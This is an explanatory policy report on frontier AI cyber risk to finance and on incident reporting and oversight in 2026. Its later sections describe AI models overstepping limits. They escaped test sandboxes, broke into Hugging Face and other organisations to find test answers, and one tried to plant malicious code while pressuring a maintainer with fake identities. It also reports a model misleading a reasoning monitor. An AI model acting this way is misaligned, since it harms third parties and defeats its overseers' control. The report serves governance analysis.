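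- Authorities should coordinate their work alongside the mock attacks and stress tests they already run, and bank boards should take responsibility for the risk and pay for defences.
- Smaller institutions could use frontier models through existing industry groups, which would spread fixed costs such as licences and specialist staff.

The last idea deserves more attention than the ESRB gives it. If running a frontier model safely cost €2 million a year (an invented figure), mostly for specialists, a bank with €10 million in annual profit could hardly justify it. Forty such banks could share the service for €50,000 each a year, but they would still have to repair their own systems, and the shared service would become another attractive target for attackers.

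The EU also has a framework for financial authorities to exchange information during a major cross-border cyber incident. The ESRB recommended it in 2021, before Mythos. It connects authorities with one another, but the ESRB now says an effective response must also include AI developers, software makers and the volunteers who maintain open-source code.

The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities followed with a joint statement in early August. They encouraged national supervisors to use it in discussions with financial firms, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). The authorities also said their oversight of critical technology suppliers would increasingly cover the risks from frontier AI. This is one of the few proposals backed by legal powers. The ESRB promised to reassess the risk every quarter.

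### From the Five Eyes to the G20

Security agencies had their own international channel in the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June, the heads of the members' cyber agencies warned in a joint statement that frontier AI would "fundamentally" change both attack and defence within months (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). The warning carried weight because these agencies see intelligence about attackers that financial authorities usually don't.

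On 28 August Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies, before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. He wrote that, for finance, the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk was the "most immediate concern". The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* read this as the most immediate threat of any kind. The FSB (2026) press release uses the phrase in a passage about frontier AI, after separate warnings about government debt, private credit and high share prices. Bailey was therefore probably ranking cyber risk first among the dangers of AI, not among all financial risks.

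Bailey advised firms to prepare for several institutions or shared suppliers failing at once, and to be able to restore important systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines without relying on anything an intruder may have altered. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* adds that he also saw a danger in differences between countries' laws, defences and ability to recover, because an incident in one country could cause damage in another.

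Bailey also wrote that support for "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" should be a priority, according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). In April he had stressed the risk of making rules too soon. By August he was asking governments to act on model releases, though the FSB's summary (2026) does not specify how.

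The FSB's most detailed work that year concerned banks as users of AI. In June it consulted on sound practices for adopting AI, and it finished them in time for the G20 meeting of 15 October. Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank, who led the work, said the practices would help institutions adopt AI responsibly while the technology changed quickly, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026). Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that safe adoption will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027. The practices may help banks avoid creating new weaknesses with their own AI tools, but they do not cover the models that criminals choose.

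### What international bodies can do

| Body | Members | Main action on frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FSB | Financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, plus international bodies | Shared information; wrote sound practices; warned the G20 |
| IMF | Almost every country | Held the spring meetings with the World Bank; published analysis and advice |
| G7 finance ministers | Seven large advanced economies | Issued a communiqué |
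| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Five English-speaking allies | Warned of rapid change within months |
| ESRB | EU central banks, supervisors and the European Commission | Issued a formal warning and a detailed note |

These bodies can call meetings, compare national practices and write standards that their members may adopt. A national supervisor can also cite their warnings when a bank's board doubts that the spending is necessary. The FSB reaches about 70 more jurisdictions through its regional groups. The IMF can advise and train supervisors in poorer countries, where banks often buy custom software from small companies that are slow to issue patches. Adrian and colleagues suggest using frontier models to search that software for flaws first, since nobody abroad is likely to do it.

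None of the five can order a developer to delay a model or to give a foreign bank access, and the financial bodies cannot easily circulate secret findings. The Five Eyes agencies can exchange classified material, so the NSA could in principle tell its British counterpart what it learned from testing a model. But neither agency could simply give those findings to the FSB, whose members include China. Banks in most countries would have to wait for a public version with the most useful details removed.

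The Five Eyes can share more because they are a small group of allies who trust each other, but sharing through the FSB protects more of the financial system because its membership is wider. As a compromise, the allies could send the FSB a short unclassified warning, such as "expect faster attacks on remote-access software this month". This would not reveal which flaws their testers had found, though it might still give an alert attacker a hint.

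### Testing models across borders

International testing before release would be one way to act on Bailey's request for safer releases "on a global basis". Similarly, Adrian and colleagues recommend that countries promote robust safety evaluations and make the results easier to compare.

A model released in California can help someone attack a bank in Ghana the same day, and most countries have no body that could test it. A common testing method would let them use another country's results. The method would need regular updating. Adrian and colleagues note that Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a standard hacking test, so the test could no longer measure further improvement.

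Britain and the United States already test models together. They did not need an agreement with Beijing to assess Kimi K3 in July, because Moonshot had already released the model, though not yet its weights. Testers need the developer's help to examine a model that has not been released.

In April, some regulators doubted that governments would coordinate a global response, given the tensions between them. The Irish Times reported similar doubts in May. Rival countries have strong reasons not to cooperate. Testers often want a version of a model without safeguards, which would also be useful as a weapon. Each country might also gain if its own developers released models immediately while its rival's developers waited. How serious these objections are depends on what countries would have to share.

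| What countries share | Benefit to financial authorities | Why a rival might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | They can have its abilities checked independently | The other side could steal it or use it for attacks |
| Test results on a common scale | They learn how dangerous it is | Results reveal how advanced its developers are |
| A release date and a rough level of cyber skill | They can prepare banks and schedule urgent work | Developers want to keep their plans secret |

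The United States and China are very unlikely to exchange unreleased models, although close allies can, as AISI's early access to American models shows. Advance notice of a release is more realistic between rivals, and even two weeks would let banks postpone risky system changes and put more staff on call. A government could still give false or late notice, and other countries would discover this only after the release.

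American and Chinese officials also held talks on AI in the autumn, where they discussed a proposed channel for communicating about AI incidents. This requires less of each side than testing, because neither has to hand over a model. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to halt an American payment system, for example, US officials could ask Beijing for help in finding them, and Chinese officials could explain that the state was not involved. This might prevent the attack from causing a diplomatic crisis.

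The channel would work only if the people at each end had accurate information and permission to share it quickly. Central banks in other countries might also need that information within hours, since their payment systems could be running the same software. The FSB has American and Chinese members and could pass on a warning that the two governments had agreed to release.

### Calls for "quick and dirty" answers

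In the autumn, European officials were still discussing how to keep up with AI. In a speech in Frankfurt on 30 September, Lagarde, who also chairs the ESRB, said the growth of AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions. Nearly nine in ten of the larger euro-area banks were already using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

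By early December, authorities faced calls to develop faster, "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies, according to *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026).

The complaint that authorities are too slow is partly fair. Attackers can now get exploits within hours, yet the ECB gave banks until the end of October just to submit plans. But the ECB had also told banks to start urgent work before then, and a rushed rule could cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. Authorities could move quickly on measures that are easy to reverse, such as a shared list of urgent flaws or a temporary contact group with software makers, and take longer over permanent rules.

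Poor patching by technology companies is harder for financial authorities to fix, and the Cyber Resilience Act's duties on software makers do not fully apply until December 2027. Until then, the authorities could publish how long major suppliers take to repair serious flaws, without giving details of unpatched ones. Banks could use those figures when choosing suppliers, although a bank that depends on one company's cloud or operating system cannot switch quickly.

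## July to December 2026: test incidents, reporting duties and outside audits

In July and August 2026, three AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models under test had attacked other organisations' computer systems. No reporting law is known to have required any of these disclosures. In the autumn, six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors.

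### Three developers report break-ins

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skill, with some safeguards off, in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

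OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier warning signs. One team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. The models began using Hugging Face accounts around 10 July. OpenAI's staff investigated after a security alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

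OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and the owners of other services whose accounts the models had used, as well as the maker of the software through which the models had escaped. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and "other government authorities", but did not name them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

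OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins by its models at three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a test environment run by an outside company, Irregular, was connected by mistake. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, and on 27 July it contacted Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations. When it told the public on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

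The news site The Information first reported Meta's case, and Meta then confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). A Meta model had broken into another company's systems, again after Irregular's environment was left connected to the internet. Irregular called this the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

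On 7 August, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask whether the company had notified any federal agency and when it had told the victim (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for answers by 7 September, but a senator's letter does not by itself compel a reply. Her questions suggest that little of this information had reached the federal government through regular channels.

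### The British testers' own incident

On 25 July, during a routine AISI test of hacking skill, models began acting against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, staff had stopped the test and isolated the machines.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the test 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

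Unlike Anthropic and Meta, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, because a human attacker would have it. It also ran the test with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. It had judged these risks acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it was too slow to revisit that judgement. Nobody was monitoring the test while it ran.

The institute told GitHub, which hosted the software project, about the incident before publishing its report on 4 August, and worked with GitHub to warn the users the model had contacted. The institute said it was treating the matter as "a serious security incident", according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Its announcement mentions no warning to a financial authority. A warning could in principle reach British banks through the NCSC, which receives AISI's findings and sits on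 CMORG.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the test "good science and reasonable practice" but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been in place from the start, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told the magazine that "you just don't test without monitoring" and saw its absence as the common failure in all the summer's cases.

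The incident complicates the case for government testing, because each official tester is another place where an accident can happen. Developers give AISI their models under voluntary agreements, as Country News notes, and often in a more dangerous form than the versions sold to the public. A law that required developers to submit models for testing would also need to set rules for the testers, such as live monitoring and a duty to warn anyone whose systems a model reaches. AISI voluntarily asked the independent testing organisation METR to review what had gone wrong.

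AISI investigated further in the autumn and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 attacked just as often in a replay when testers told it the target was a real, unrelated person. A clearer warning in the instructions therefore probably would not have been enough.

### Discovery was slower than disclosure

| Organisation | Attack on outsiders began | Organisation found out | Affected parties told | Public told |
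|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 10 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic (first three cases) | April, in the earliest case | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | GitHub before 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Not public by 7 August | Not public by 7 August | Not public by 7 August | 5 August |

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed their incidents publicly within about a week of discovering them. Discovery took ten days at OpenAI, about three months in Anthropic's earliest July case and about seven months for the January incident. A stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference, because a deadline normally starts when the company discovers the problem.

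Better monitoring might have helped more. OpenAI said that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident. Anthropic tested similar monitors on its own cases and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor.

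First reports can also be wrong about causes. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. After more experiments, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. Early reports are therefore most useful for telling victims which systems to check, and the cause can be explained later.

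Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that such models have "gone rogue", because the phrase takes attention away from the people who switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. They argue that the OpenAI models followed their instructions and that nobody had enforced any limits. They are right that better isolation would have prevented most of the harm. But the later experiments suggest that the models' behaviour was also a problem, since some continued after they had good evidence that their targets were real.

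For a bank, the weeks before discovery matter most, because an intruder could be using stolen passwords that the bank has no reason to change. Once a bank notices a serious incident, it usually has to tell its supervisor quickly. US banks have 36 hours from deciding that an incident is serious enough to report. Financial authorities would therefore probably hear about an AI break-in from the victim, who may not know where it came from. Hugging Face reported its intrusion five days before OpenAI identified itself as the source. In those five days, a supervisor with a similar report from a bank could not have asked the developer to stop the test.

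### Why California's law did not apply

Most of the leading American developers are based in California, where the law SB 53 has required them since January 2026 to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state hearing that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

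One reason was that the law targets very serious harm. It covers incidents that kill or injure someone, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The other reason, according to KQED, was that the law does not cover the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

It makes some sense to exempt tests, because testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. A law that counted every success as an incident would send the state more reports than it could handle and discourage companies from testing hard. But the exemption could cover only what happens inside the test environment. Developers would not have to report a model that only broke into a simulated network, but if it reached a system whose owner had never agreed to take part, they would have to tell the owner and the state.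 All the summer's cases would have had to be reported under this rule.

The federal AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, has the same gap. It cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger, but its reporting duty excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the incident.

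Large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But these summaries cover what might happen, so officials would not learn from them that a model had just broken into another business.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI case. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next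 Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

### Who receives the reports

Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

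| Law | Main duty discussed here | Timing | Who receives the information | Financial authorities' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | None reported |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | New York State | The oversight office is inside the state's financial supervisor |
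| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit | Every year from 2028 | The auditor, in the first place | None reported |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | None reported |

New York, unusually, placed the law's oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Staff who learn of a dangerous incident at a developer will work in the same department as bank examiners and could warn them within a day. The department could also warn the Federal Reserve or foreign supervisors if confidentiality rules allowed it.

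The penalties are small for companies this large. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. A developer is more likely to comply to avoid an embarrassing investigation, or because it needs the state's goodwill, than to avoid the fine.

The EU's written rules go further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. But Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that tools a company builds for its own use and never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime. OpenAI's research model seems to fall into this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the break-in but was on sale, so the EU might have been entitled to a report on that model if the incident counted as serious.

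Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information about 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A central bank in one of the other countries would have to rely on news reports or a foreign authority to learn about an incident.

### Outside reviewers and their terms

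OpenAI and Anthropic each invited METR to investigate their incidents. Their agreements with METR show how much an outside review depends on what the company allows.

OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study how the models behaved between 26 June and 13 July. According to Mission Local, the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went, or how well the company had investigated and repaired them. The reviewers could therefore explain a good deal about why the models had attacked Hugging Face, but could not tell the public whether OpenAI should have acted on the warning signs of late May, a month before the period they studied.

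Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, which the two could agree to extend. METR could read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. These terms are much better suited to finding out who knew what and when. But Anthropic offered them voluntarily, and another company could offer less.

### The White House Accord

On 4 September state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois, including Wiener, called on AI companies to agree an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. The federal government got a voluntary agreement of its own on 29 September, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

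On 3 December, the White House announced more precise terms, saying that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies thus hire their own auditors, as banks and other businesses do. But bank supervisors have other ways to check the result. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to commission a report from an outside expert, and can appoint the expert itself if it doesn't trust the bank's choice. The accord is voluntary, so it gives officials no such power over a developer. A company could choose an auditor who asks easy questions, or limit the review as OpenAI limited METR's.

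The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may sign contracts without knowing what the auditors will have to check. They could solve this by promising in the contract to apply the standards once they are issued.

Neither deadline requires publication, so a bank supervisor who wanted to know whether a developer monitored its tests might never see the audit. Publishing the full audit would be unwise, because a detailed list of a developer's weak points would help thieves. The auditor could instead publish a short opinion on whether the company met each standard. It could give the full report to the government's model testers and, if the report concerned a service that banks use, to bank supervisors.

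A company that missed the deadline would break a promise to the president, but the accord creates no legal penalty. Officials could still take away the company's government contracts or use other powers, as they did in June when they imposed export controls on Anthropic. A company that publicly claimed to have passed an audit it had failed could also be sued for misleading customers or investors. These threats give the accord some force, but they depend on who is in office and what those officials think of the company.

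The accord has an advantage over the state laws because the federal audits could start in January 2027, while Illinois's start in 2028. If the first auditors ask whether anyone watches dangerous tests while they run, they will address the weakness that Martin saw in all the summer's cases. However, Irregular and other testing companies are not among the six signatories, so the auditors would have to reach them through the developers' contracts.

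### Anthropic holds back new models

Three days before those terms appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and on making models behave as intended. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

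No authority is known to have ordered either measure. In April, Anthropic kept one model from the public. In November, it applied the same idea to all its new frontier models, when it had more to lose by letting competitors get ahead. If the pause holds, criminals will not be able to buy access to Anthropic's next model while the company considers its filters too weak.

The benefit to banks depends on other developers, who can keep releasing models. Anthropic decides for itself when the filters are good enough and can end the pause at any time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate doesn't cover the release pause, which could make a bigger difference to what attackers can use.

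OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model in August until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026), and its largest planned run of one kind of training was still on hold at the end of that month. Both companies showed that they could stop expensive work without being ordered to. But a supervisor cannot base a plan for the banking system on these pauses, because the developers decide how long they last.

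### An early-warning system borrowed from banking

In a paper published in July, Mehta proposes a more predictable approach, which would apply ideas from bank regulation to the models that developers use and test internally. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors realised that they had watched individual banks but missed dangers building up across the whole system. New international standards, called Basel III, required banks to fund themselves with more capital, which is money that can absorb losses. Riskier banks need more capital, and supervisors can ask for extra when lending grows too fast.

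The first part of the proposal is a reporting system. Developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and loss of control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would rank the reports and pass them to expert groups, which would have agreed in advance how to respond.

The summer's incidents are a good argument for having a coordinator. Anthropic and Meta both had incidents involving environments run by Irregular, much as several banks can suffer when a shared supplier fails. Anthropic identified its cases on 24 July. A coordinator who heard that day could have asked Irregular which other developers it served, then told them to check their records. Meta may already have known about its case by then, but no public system existed to make sure that it did.

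The second part would decide how much protection each model needs. It uses three measures. The first estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

*compute at risk = C × A × R*

C is the amount of computing used to train the model. A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many outside systems and people it can affect, both scored from 0 to 1. The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for more if the expert is independent of the developer and has full access. For example, Mehta provisionally gives full access to the model's inner workings a weight of 1 and ordinary customer access a weight of 0.2. The third measure is a score for how reliably the model behaves safely under pressure.

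A model would need more isolation, more audits or a slower release if its first score was high, its third score was low, or few people had tested it.

An invented example shows a difficulty with the first measure. Suppose a model has a C of 100 and an A of 0.9.

| Assumption | R | Compute at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer believes the model is isolated | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| The coordinator sets a minimum for powerful models | 0.10 | 9 |
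| The model actually reaches the internet | 0.50 | 45 |

The developer's mistaken belief makes the model look 50 times safer than it is. OpenAI made this kind of mistake in July, when it wrongly thought its test environment was closed. Mehta anticipates the problem and proposes a minimum value of R for powerful models. In the example, this minimum reduces the error to a factor of five, but somebody still has to choose it without knowing how good the isolation is.

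Developers would also have a reason to choose flattering numbers. Banks did this with their own risk models, so the Basel rules now make them count at least 72.5% of the risk that a standard formula gives, however low their own estimate is. Mehta suggests standard tables for A and R and audits of how companies use them. This would help, but a bank's loans appear in its accounts, and no similar record exists for an AI model's ability to cause harm.

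Mehta accepts that the analogy fails in other ways too. AI can change within weeks, while lending booms build up over years. A central bank can lend to healthy banks during a panic, but no authority can recall a model that has spread out of control. Mehta also concedes that precise-looking scores could give false assurance, and proposes testing the system in exercises before anyone relies on it.

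The choice of coordinator may be the hardest problem. Mehta suggests one option for the United States, in which the Commerce Department's export control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would assess them. Neither has the power to demand reports, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot. Developers would be sending their most worrying results to the department that stopped Anthropic's sales in June. Mehta recognises that a coordinator could punish companies that fall out of political favour, and he proposes legal limits on the use of reports, court review and an expiry date for the scheme. Those protections would need legislation, so the voluntary pilot would begin without them.

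The reporting system could start without the scores, but it needs a list of contacts, a common form and an agreement about what counts as urgent. Mehta's expert groups include one for cyberattacks but none for finance, so bank supervisors would need seats in the cyber group to be warned of threats before reading about them in the news.
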